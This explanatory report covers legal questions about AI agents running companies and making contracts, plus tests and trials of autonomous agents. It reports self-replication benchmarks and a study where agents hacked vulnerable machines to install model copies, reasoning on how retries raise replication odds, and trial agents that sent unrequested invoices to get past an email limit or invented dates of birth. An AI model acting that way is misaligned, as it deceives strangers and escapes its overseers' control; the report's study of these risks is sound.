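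Bayern's second reply does not depend on the 90-day rule. The founder sets up two LLCs and makes each a member of the other. When the founder withdraws from both, each company still has the other as a member, so the 90 days never begin, even though no human remains in the structure.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who responded to Bayern in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), doubts that existing LLC law gives software any such status. One difficulty is that the uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear whose agreement the company is following once the last member has left. The ring of two companies avoids that problem, but a judge might well treat it as a sham because each company's consent comes only from the other.

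Companies without owners have precedents. Many American non-profit corporations have no members, and the Cayman Islands allow foundation companies to operate without any. But these bodies have directors or supervisors who answer for them, whereas Bayern's structure has no managers either.

No court appears to have ruled on the question. The nearest American decisions hold that the inventor on a patent and the author of a copyrighted work must be human, but they don't settle whether a human must control a company. A test case could take a long time to arise, because public registers often don't list an LLC's members, and nobody has a reason to ask about them while the company pays its bills. If a court found that a company controlled by an agent had dissolved, it could appoint a receiver to pay the debts and distribute what remained, but the receiver would need the key to the company's wallet.

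### LoPucki's warning about algorithmic entities

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted that Bayern's method could work but worried about who would use it. LoPucki defined an algorithmic entity as a company or similar body that an algorithm controls. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have an advantage over human competitors because nobody can imprison an algorithm. LoPucki did not expect states to stop them, because states compete for registration fees, and a company that one state refuses can register in another and trade across the country.

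LoPucki's point that outsiders often cannot tell who controls a company still holds, and the United States now collects less information about ownership than it planned to. The limits of software are also no longer a good reason to dismiss his warning, as they were in 2018, when software was far too weak to run a business by itself.

The claim about crime is weaker, because a company without members would be badly suited to it. The company could not truthfully name a responsible party to the IRS or a controlling person to a bank. The founder could get the EIN and the account before leaving the company, but it would then depend on nobody asking whether those details were still correct. A criminal who wants a bank account can hire a front, which is a familiar method and doesn't depend on an untested reading of LLC law.

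An agent that works through a front has nearly the same practical control over a company as it would through a memberless LLC. The main difference is that a front who is the legal owner can remove the agent, cooperate with the police or sell the company. Bayern's memberless LLC would therefore appeal mostly to a developer who wanted nobody, including the developer, to be able to take the company back.

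### Delaware's proposed AI company

John Nay, an academic and the founder of the compliance software company Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from running a company "with no human at the helm". He is now helping Delaware write a law on companies run by software. In July 2026, he and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, proposed a version with an accountable owner in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

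An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would be a separate legal person with an AI agent as its manager. It would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with temporary exemptions from some rules. Delaware had launched the initiative behind the trial a year earlier (Delaware News, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025).

*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill of 2 June, would require every AIC to have exactly one member, either an individual or a Delaware company. In practice the member would be a company, because the sandbox does not accept applications from individuals. The applicant must name a human contact and swear that it can switch the agent off.

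Under the draft, an AIC dissolves if it loses its member, and its operating agreement cannot override this, so Bayern's first route would be blocked. The draft also bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC, so AICs could not directly own one another in a ring. But it does not mention LLCs owned by an AIC. Two AICs might therefore satisfy the wording if each owned an ordinary LLC that was the other's member, though the committee that admits applicants could reject them.

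The member has to give the company enough capital. Besides being able to pay its debts as they fall due and having enough money for its line of business, an AIC must meet two numerical conditions:

assets − liabilities > M

cash + cash equivalents ≥ M

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, *M*, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $50,000, an AIC with liabilities of $200,000 would need assets of more than $250,000, at least $50,000 of them in cash or short-term securities. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a lawsuit the company may lose. Cash means money, currency or an unrestricted bank balance, so cryptocurrency apparently doesn't count and an AIC would in practice need an account with a bank or broker. The draft differs considerably from the billionaire Mark Cuban's suggestion on X in April that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin.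 Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

The agent must record every action it takes, and the member must keep the company's records for at least two years after the test. If someone sues over the agent's decision, the draft presumes that the agent knew any fact it held or could derive, and that it intended whatever an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

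Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose who its member is, that the member has liability protection, that the state does not endorse the test, when the test will end and where to complain. Anyone who then deals with the AIC accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear a dispute. This may deter a customer in another state from pursuing a $200 complaint.

An AIC may pursue any lawful business except banking, though it can be a bank's customer. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for at most 24 months. Since the sandbox could start up to six months after enactment, the Act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

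None of this is law. On 19 November Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. State Representative Cyndie Romer told Spotlight Delaware that the assembly would not consider it until 2027. To pass, the proposal would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber because it creates a tax.

### The dispute over the AIC

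Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce will happen anyway, and that a legal form gives injured people somebody to sue. If the United States offers no such form, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied the matter, adds that AI agents are already making transactions without anyone clearly accountable for mistakes. Callahan cites the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which gives agents access to its trading platforms.

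It is doubtful that this example requires a new defendant, since a customer could presumably sue Morgan Stanley. When a known firm uses an agent, there is already a legal person behind it. The lack of a defendant is a real problem with unaided agents, but they could not join the sandbox, and people who want to hide offshore are unlikely to volunteer for logs and audits. The trial would mostly produce evidence about firms willing to follow rules, though that could still be useful to legislators, who have little evidence of any kind.

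Liability has drawn the most criticism. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the protection for members looked too generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Meyer for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. He warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states may do with AI.

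Owners of an ordinary LLC already have limited liability, with no fixed minimum capital and no duty to log what their software does. An AIC's member could also get an exemption from particular Delaware rules, if the committee granted it and the agency responsible for those rules agreed. And if the AIC had adequate capital when it acted, nobody could hold the member liable merely because the company was the member's instrument or agent. The protection would not cover fraud, wilful lawbreaking, or business outside the company's stated purpose that the member knew or should have known about.

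Two clauses in the draft conflict over how far the member is protected from the company's debts. Suppose an AIC with $300,000 in assets causes $2 million of damage. Under one clause, the member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so the victims would share $300,000. The other clause requires the member to keep adding capital whenever the company falls short, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, it could make the member pay for most of the damage, so the member would have much less protection than either supporters or critics of the liability shield assume. It would be better for the legislature to resolve this conflict than to leave it to a court.

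The draft would also limit public oversight of the sandbox. At a 2025 meeting of Delaware's AI Commission, Callahan described the sandbox as a place to test agents "with regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. But under the draft, the records that companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and the committee would have to publish only a final report, up to six months after the last test. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but a trial meant to inform legislation is much less useful if outsiders cannot examine the failures.

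The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out that the proposal's two public advocates are the official who would run the programme and the founder of a firm helping to build it. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and appoint two of its ten voting members. Delaware also has a financial interest in the proposal. Company taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". An AIC would pay $1,000 a year, compared with $300 for an ordinary Delaware LLC.

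The bill excludes only banking from the businesses an AIC may run. When a reporter from Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said no company would do that in the real world. The committee could reject such an application, and federal law would still apply to the plant. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, points out that the duties to hold capital, keep logs and make disclosures do not by themselves settle whether a particular contract binds the company.

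### State laws against AI personhood

Delaware is considering a type of company that AI agents could manage, while four other states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, beginning with Idaho in 2022. AI was not always the main target of these laws. Utah's forbids its public bodies to recognise the personhood of AI, plants, animals, land or bodies of water, and is partly about a dispute over whether rivers can have rights.

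These laws have little effect on companies that software controls. Bayern's argument doesn't require the program to be a legal person, because the LLC already is one. The same is true of an AIC. An AIC doing business in Utah would still be a Delaware company. States ordinarily recognise companies formed elsewhere and let the home state's law govern their internal management.

A law restricting who can manage a company would matter more. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The ban on management roles would conflict directly with Delaware's plan. It might make less difference to a company like Manfred's, even though Manfred's is in Ohio, because a human owner could take the title of manager and approve whatever the agent suggested.

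## Can an agent sign a binding contract?

An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, because it is not a legal person, but it can make one that binds the person or company using it. Software has made such contracts for decades. When a carmaker's stock system orders parts and the supplier's system confirms the order, the contract binds both companies even if no employee at either one has seen it.

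### The statutes on electronic agents

Lawyers once worried that such an order might not count as a contract, since a contract requires agreement and no human had agreed to the purchase. In the United States, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, settled the point. 49 states have adopted this model statute. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. An AI agent fits this definition. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one.

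According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A company that sets a program to buy parts has in effect agreed in advance to what the program buys. Under Section 9, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, so a buyer cannot avoid an order by saying that the computer placed it. The drafters regarded software as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

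The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This condition is easy to meet when a known customer uses an agent, but much harder when nobody knows whose agent it is.

UETA gives people less protection from their agents' mistakes than from their own. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's automated website can cancel the order if the site offered no chance to correct the error. To cancel, the buyer must report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as the seller instructs, and not have benefited from them. But if the buyer's agent mistakenly orders 1,000, this rule does not apply, and the buyer has to rely on the general law of mistake.

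Outside the United States, the most relevant text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under its rules, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree on whose act a system's output counts as. If they haven't, it counts as the act of the person who used the system to produce it. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

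An unexpected result does not by itself stop an agent's action from being attributed to its user, but an optional article can prevent the other party from relying on that action. Suppose an agent working for a firm of five people orders 5,000 office chairs. A supplier that knows the firm's size cannot rely on the order, because the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier should know that. A supplier that knows nothing about the firm probably can rely on the order.

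These texts are clearer about whether a contract exists than about what its terms are. A shopper who clicks "I agree" has usually had a chance to read the terms, but a person may instruct an agent weeks before it reaches the checkout. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks whether the acceptance is the user's earlier configuration or the agent's later click. Treating the click as acceptance may bind the user to an arbitration clause that no human has read, while treating the configuration as acceptance means the user agreed before anybody knew what the terms would be. UETA leaves the question to ordinary contract law.

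### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade by mistake

The leading decision on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2, a trading firm, traded with its own software. In April 2017, the two companies' programs produced very strange trades.

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. That program accounted for about 98% of the market-making on the exchange, and it stopped placing new orders for ether in exchange for bitcoin.
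2. By 19 April few orders were left. The exchange's software wrongly concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and began buying ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's software could no longer find enough market prices to work from. It fell back on a price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had written into the code for such cases: 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
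4. The two sides matched. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received roughly 12.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. Quoine replied that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake.

Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Neither rule is easy to apply to trades that no human knew about until they were over.

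The majority held that the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time of writing the program until the contract is made. The court therefore asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he did not. Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price unlikely. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine was liable for cancelling them. The trial judge had already refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, whose price had since risen sharply, so B2C2 could claim only damages.

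One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he would have asked what Boonen would have thought if he had known what was happening. That was clear from the email Boonen sent Quoine the next morning, headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody else had yet acquired rights in the bitcoin.

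The majority's test depends on B2C2's software being deterministic and doing only what Boonen had programmed it to do. Nobody writes a price into a language model this way. A developer trains the model, a customer tells the agent to trade, and neither may have thought about the price the agent eventually accepts. The majority also counted the knowledge of whoever runs the program, which suggests that the customer's knowledge would matter. But a customer who lets an agent work unsupervised will usually know nothing about a particular trade, so the other side could hardly ever prove that the customer knew of its mistake.

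The result would be especially odd if the agent's log showed that it had recognised a misprinted price and hurried to buy. The customer might keep the profit because no human would have known about the mistake. Mance's test would avoid this, because a court would ask how a person would have reacted to the facts, whatever kind of software made the contract. UNCITRAL considered writing a rule on how to determine a user's state of mind, but left the matter to the courts.

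### A chatbot's false promise

A company can also owe money because of what its software tells a customer, even if the software signs nothing. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had visited the airline's website in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother, and a chatbot there said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the discount.

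Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another or to check one against the other.

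The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The damages were $650.88, the difference between the fare paid and the $979.48 the flights would have cost with the discount. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

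Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, and the airline hurt its case by citing contract terms without producing them. A company that produced clear terms might fare better. Still, under the decision's reasoning, a company that lets an agent talk to customers but forbids it to sign anything may still be liable for what the agent tells them.

### The Ninth Circuit on shopping agents

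No court appears to have decided whether a purchase by an agent built on a language model binds its user. The closest American ruling concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, the court held that a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's.

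On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated that order. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

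That is also how UETA treats electronic agents, but the decision concerns federal and Californian laws against hacking, not contract law. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns against reading the decision too broadly, because it depended on how this particular tool worked. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its maker's servers and logs in from there. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, notes that retailers can still enforce their terms of service. If a shop's terms forbid AI agents, a customer who sends one anyway may be breaking a contract with the shop, even though the visit isn't hacking.

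### Why the law of agency fits poorly

The word "agent" suggests a different set of rules, those for an employee or broker who makes a deal for somebody else, the principal. The deal binds the principal if the agent had *actual authority*, which comes from what the principal told the agent, or *apparent authority*, which comes from what the principal led the other side to believe. For example, a company that makes someone its purchasing manager may have to honour an order it had privately told the manager not to place.

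An AI agent doesn't qualify as an agent under the standard American legal definition. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes that definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf, and the other person to consent. Software is not a person and cannot legally consent. Under the *Restatement*, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

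A human agent who exceeds both kinds of authority is normally liable to the other side, because they implicitly promised that the authority existed. An AI agent cannot take on this liability because, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) points out, nobody can sue it and it has no legal title to any assets. If courts let users reject every contract that went beyond their instructions, suppliers would bear the cost of agents they could not control.

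Treating the agent as a tool avoids this by making the user responsible, but that can be harsh on a user whose instructions were vague. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, how much it may borrow, or whether it may hire other agents. A human employee would probably ask, but if an AI agent doesn't, the user may have to honour commitments they never considered.

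The two approaches often lead to the same result, since a seller that receives an order through a customer's own login has good reason to think the customer authorised it. They are more likely to differ when the seller can see the agent's limits. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses protocols that let an agent show a seller how much authority it has. If the agent presents a credential with a $50 limit and the seller accepts a $6,000 order, the seller can hardly claim it was misled. Such a credential would protect the user from some of the agent's mistakes if sellers read it.

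### Who owes the bill for an unwanted server

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to rent a server for one month at $50. The agent instead reserves a much larger machine for a year at $500 a month, a commitment of $6,000.

With delegated access, the engineer's firm owes the money. The account is in the firm's name, the firm let the agent use the login, and cloud providers' terms generally make customers responsible for everything done through their accounts. The firm could argue that the provider should have noticed a mistake, but this would probably fail because companies routinely reserve servers for a year. A spending limit on the firm's card might block the payment, but it would not cancel the debt. The firm could try to recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that such companies use disclaimers to shift responsibility to users, though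 a court might refuse to enforce a disclaimer that shifted all of it.

With fronted access, the person named on the account owes the $6,000 because they accepted the provider's terms. They can't avoid the debt by arguing that the agent was in control, because they gave it that control. If the front was acting for a developer who runs the agent and benefits from it, the provider may be able to claim from the developer as well, since the common law often lets a supplier sue a principal who stayed hidden when the contract was made. If the front is a company, the company alone normally owes the debt. If that company is a shell with $200 in the bank, the provider can end up with a judgment that isn't worth enforcing.

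When an agent gains access unaided, the provider usually can't enforce the contract against the person named on the account. If the agent used a stolen login, the login's owner neither made the contract nor allowed the agent to make it, and generally owes nothing. The owner may still have to prove the theft, and a business customer that was careless with its password may be liable under the provider's terms. If the agent invented the customer, the provider can't sue the person named on the account because that person doesn't exist.

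The provider's best target is then whoever set the agent running. If a developer launched it and told it to rent a server, the rental is fairly clearly the developer's act and the developer owes the money, though the provider has to identify the developer to collect it. But if the agent was running on stolen model weights, or had escaped its developer's control, it is hard to say the developer was using it to rent servers, so the E-SIGN Act's condition might not be met. The provider could still sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to prove carelessness, and it may end up with no one to bill. Its actual loss would probably be well under $6,000, because it can switch off the machine as soon as a payment fails and rent it to someone else.

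### The contract between two ClawBank agents

Some months after Manfred formed its company, ClawBank and a second start-up, Shodai, announced that two "incorporated AI agents" had negotiated, signed and carried out a contract with each other. In the companies' account, reported by the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained, ClawBank's founder, Conder, gave the agents a single goal, to "find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." The agents settled on the sale of a logo and agreed on the scope, price, deadline, conditions for acceptance and a single milestone. They signed through an ordinary electronic signature service and linked the signed document to a program on Shodai's system that tracks the deal.

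The companies call this a Ricardian contract, which the programmer Ian Grigg introduced in 1996. It combines text that a court can read with data or code that a computer can process. The Model Law accepts contracts written in code and UETA does not prohibit them, so the format poses little difficulty. If the text and the code conflicted, a court would have to determine which one the parties meant to prevail.

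Despite the phrase "incorporated AI agents", the parties to the contract would be the two companies, and the agents would be the tools they used to sign it. Unchained does not name the companies or their owners. If each company had an owner who agreed to let its agent trade, the contract is probably as binding as one made through two stock-ordering systems, and Conder's broad instruction would make it hard to argue that the agents exceeded their authority.

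Both agents came from ClawBank, so the two companies may have had the same owner. Companies with the same owner can still make valid contracts with each other, but the owner has little reason to have one sue the other. The deal is evidence that agents can negotiate and complete a small sale. It would test the law better if the companies had different owners and one refused to pay.

### Suppliers that take payment first

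A supplier needs an enforceable contract mainly when it performs before it is paid. A landlord or lender has to know who will owe the money next year. A cloud provider that is paid in advance for each hour doesn't need to know this, because it can stop the server when the balance runs out. The 1999 official comments to UETA describe a similar case, in which a visitor who enters a website without identifying herself or agreeing to anything may get access without creating any legal relationship.

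An agent can rent a prepaid server without human help, even if no court would hold anyone to the agreement. A supplier that accepts x402 payments may never ask whether a person or company is behind the wallet. Card payments are riskier for the supplier because the cardholder's bank can reverse them if the card turns out to be stolen.

Such an agent is still at a disadvantage, because it cannot enforce promises made to it. If it pays $6,000 for a year and the provider switches the server off after a week, the agent can't sue, and any person entitled to claim the money back might have to admit to launching the agent. Paying by the hour would be safer, because at $500 a month it puts about 70 cents at risk at a time.

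## What have tests and real-world trials shown?

To rent a prepaid server without human help, an AI agent has to get money, pay a provider that doesn't ask who the customer is, and keep the server running. Each step looks possible for at least some agents, but a single agent may not be able to complete them all. The evidence comes from laboratory tests of self-replication and from trials in which agents run small businesses with real money.

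### The UK institute's replication scores

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created a benchmark called RepliBench that divides self-replication into separate tasks, such as passing the KYC checks required by financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

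The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto a new machine and keeping access to it. A simplified test may be most misleading on the tasks where the models scored highest, because real banks and providers check identity at these early steps. A government laboratory can hardly send forged documents to a real bank, so it has to imitate the bank's check. One imitation cannot represent all such checks, since some commercial identity-checking products accept under 1% of forged documents and others more than 10%.

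The UK AI Security Institute warns that its tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and that success on them does not guarantee success outside the tests. It judged the models of 2025 unlikely to replicate under real conditions. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a perfect score would not by itself change this judgement, because it would not show that a model could replicate or that it would try. But the institute also says that it may generally underestimate what models can do, and it tested none released after October 2025.

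### How a 60% score can mean 13% or 94%

Suppose an agent has to get money, rent a server, install a copy of itself there and keep the copy running. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all four is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

This sounds reassuring until one lets the agent try again. Its chance of completing the chain at least once in twenty independent attempts is

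1 − (1 − 0.13)²⁰ ≈ 0.94

Neither number is a forecast, and the first is probably too high for 2025 models because their abilities were uneven. If the four rates were 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the chance of completing the chain would be under 9%.

The second number is correct only if each attempt has an independent chance of success, and often it doesn't. If a bank requires a visit to a branch, an agent that fails once will fail all twenty times. In the extreme case, 13% would mean that the agent always succeeds with 13% of providers and never with the rest, so retrying with the same provider would not help. The agent would do better to try many providers, and its success would then depend more on the least careful provider than on the average one.

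Failures also alert defenders. If each failed attempt has a one-in-five chance of leading somebody to notice the agent and block it for good, its chance of succeeding within twenty attempts falls from 94% to about 43%.

However, an agent rarely has to start over. If its server shuts down, for example, it may still have its money. With a 60% chance of success on each try and up to three tries per step, an agent would complete a step 94% of the time and the whole chain 77% of the time, again assuming the tries are independent. The 60% figure is therefore compatible with almost any conclusion until we know how failures happen and what the agent loses when it fails.

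Running a business is also harder because the agent has to succeed nearly every time. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft benchmark that checks the records an agent leaves in a database instead of relying on the agent's own report of success. It then tests whether the agent can do the task twenty times in a row. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the agent would manage this only 12% of the time, which would be too unreliable for bookkeeping but might be enough for theft.

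### Copying onto hacked machines

In 2026, models improved at the later steps. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports an experiment published in May by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI agents. The researchers told models to replicate themselves, gave them ordinary Linux tools and directed them to systems with deliberate security holes. A successful agent broke into a machine, copied model weights and supporting software onto it, started the copy and checked that the copy answered requests. In some runs, the copy then attacked the next machine.

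Within a year, the share of complete successes rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Neither company has released the weights of its leading models, so in those runs the agent presumably installed an openly available model instead of a copy of itself. The scores aren't comparable with the institute's because the tasks were different and the targets were easier than a well-defended company would be.

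An agent that hacks into a machine gains access without human help and needs no account, payment or contract, so it avoids every identity check at a bank or cloud provider. Its hold on the machine is less secure than a paying customer's, because the owner can shut the machine down on discovering the intrusion. Experts who spoke to Live Science pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. They were more worried about criminals using such agents than about agents acting for themselves.

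### What the businesses started with

Two start-ups, Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs, have published several trials with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an OpenAI model ran an existing app business for a day in July 2026. In its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had three days to start a business from nothing. Andon Labs has agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench) compares three models that each launched five businesses on 30 November.

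| Trial | What people supplied | What the agent had to get |
|---|---|---|
| App business, 24 hours | A working iPhone app with 61 users, a computer, an email address, $250 in a Meow account and a $100 virtual card | Accounts for advertising and posting, more users |
| Seven new businesses, 72 hours | For each: a computer, $300 in a Meow account, a Stripe account, an email address, browsing tools meant to cope with CAPTCHAs | A product, customers |
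| Fifteen new businesses, 77 hours | For each: $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe, web hosting, email | An idea, outside accounts, customers |
| Stockholm café | A lease and about $21,000 | Electricity, internet, permits, suppliers, staff |
| San Francisco shop | A three-year lease and $100,000 | Stock, staff, customers |

All the agents started with money, and people had already set up ways for them to use it. The trials mainly test whether an agent can use this delegated access to earn more.

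Commercial platforms offer similar packages. Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026) tested the platform of that name, whose makers say it created more than 6,000 autonomous companies within a month. A "CEO" agent passes work to specialised agents, which can build a product, put up a website, run a database, set up payment links and send sales emails. The French magazine asked for a service that checks whether AI agents can find and understand a company's website. The CEO agent began with a "founding interview", in which it researched competitors, asked questions and suggested prices. The magazine called its company fictitious, and none of these functions requires a new legal entity, so the 6,000 "companies" may not all be legally registered.

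### The $447 loss

The balance of Bottleneck Labs' first agent fell by $99.50, from $350.00 to $250.50, although Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447 in its headline. The $99.50 drop equals the price of a campaign the agent set up with TestFi, a service that recruits people to try out apps.

The remaining $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model. Bottleneck Labs counted this cost in its second trial, where the "nearly $3,200" lost included about $2,800 for running the models and $360 in other spending. The first agent read 320.7 million tokens, the fragments into which models divide text, so the price would be a little over $1 per million. This is plausible if many requests repeated the same text, because providers often charge less for repeated input. The $347.50 would be about $14 an hour, compared with roughly $1 an hour for the cheap model that Qu and colleagues cite.

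The agent could write software but had trouble reaching customers. It couldn't post on Reddit or the product-launch site Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying advertisements through Apple and Meta. It then turned to TestFi, where it designed the campaign to give testers an incentive to buy the app, in effect paying people to become its customers.

Even with legitimate access to two sources of money, the agent spent part of its day failing to pay a bill of less than $100. A fault at Meow kept it from seeing its card's security code. Its session with the second card provider had expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address, which opened an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer but didn't have the bank login, and finally emailed TestFi to ask for payment instructions.

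The agent had more success when a person helped it. It asked the founder of a patients' group for permission to promote the app on the group's forum, and the founder agreed. A bot check then blocked the agent from posting, so it asked the founder to post for it, and the founder did agree. After 24 hours, the app had five more users and no new revenue.

### Invoices to strangers

The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial had an even simpler instruction, to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Most chose to sleep more than half the time, including one that slept for over 40 hours.

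The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to audit software projects. When it reached the limit on its email account, it bought a subscription to another email service, which blocked it after 113 messages. It then noticed that Stripe emails customers when a business issues an invoice, so it sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, to people who had never ordered anything. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". An agent built on xAI's Grok 4.5 also used Stripe invoices to get past an email limit, but they totalled only $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

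Neither agent had to deceive Stripe about who it was, because Bottleneck Labs had supplied the accounts. A limit on outgoing payments would not have stopped the invoices either, because sending an invoice doesn't spend money. If anyone had paid, it would have been the trial's first revenue, and an observer who looked only at the balance might have called the business a success.

### Fifteen businesses without a profit

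Andon Labs prohibited agents in MMM-Bench from sending unsolicited sales messages. All twelve sales came through Google advertisements, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

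Because the ranking is by profit, the model that did the least came first. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only one that made steady sales, mostly of same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for building permits. Its five businesses lost $1,013 in total, which implies they spent about $2.45 for each dollar they took in. These figures leave out the cost of running the models, which Bottleneck Labs' experience suggests can exceed all other costs.

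The agents also differed in how they handled identity and consent. GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business, and asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth, which it called "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon needed less help and completed tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice invented a date of birth on a sign-up form.

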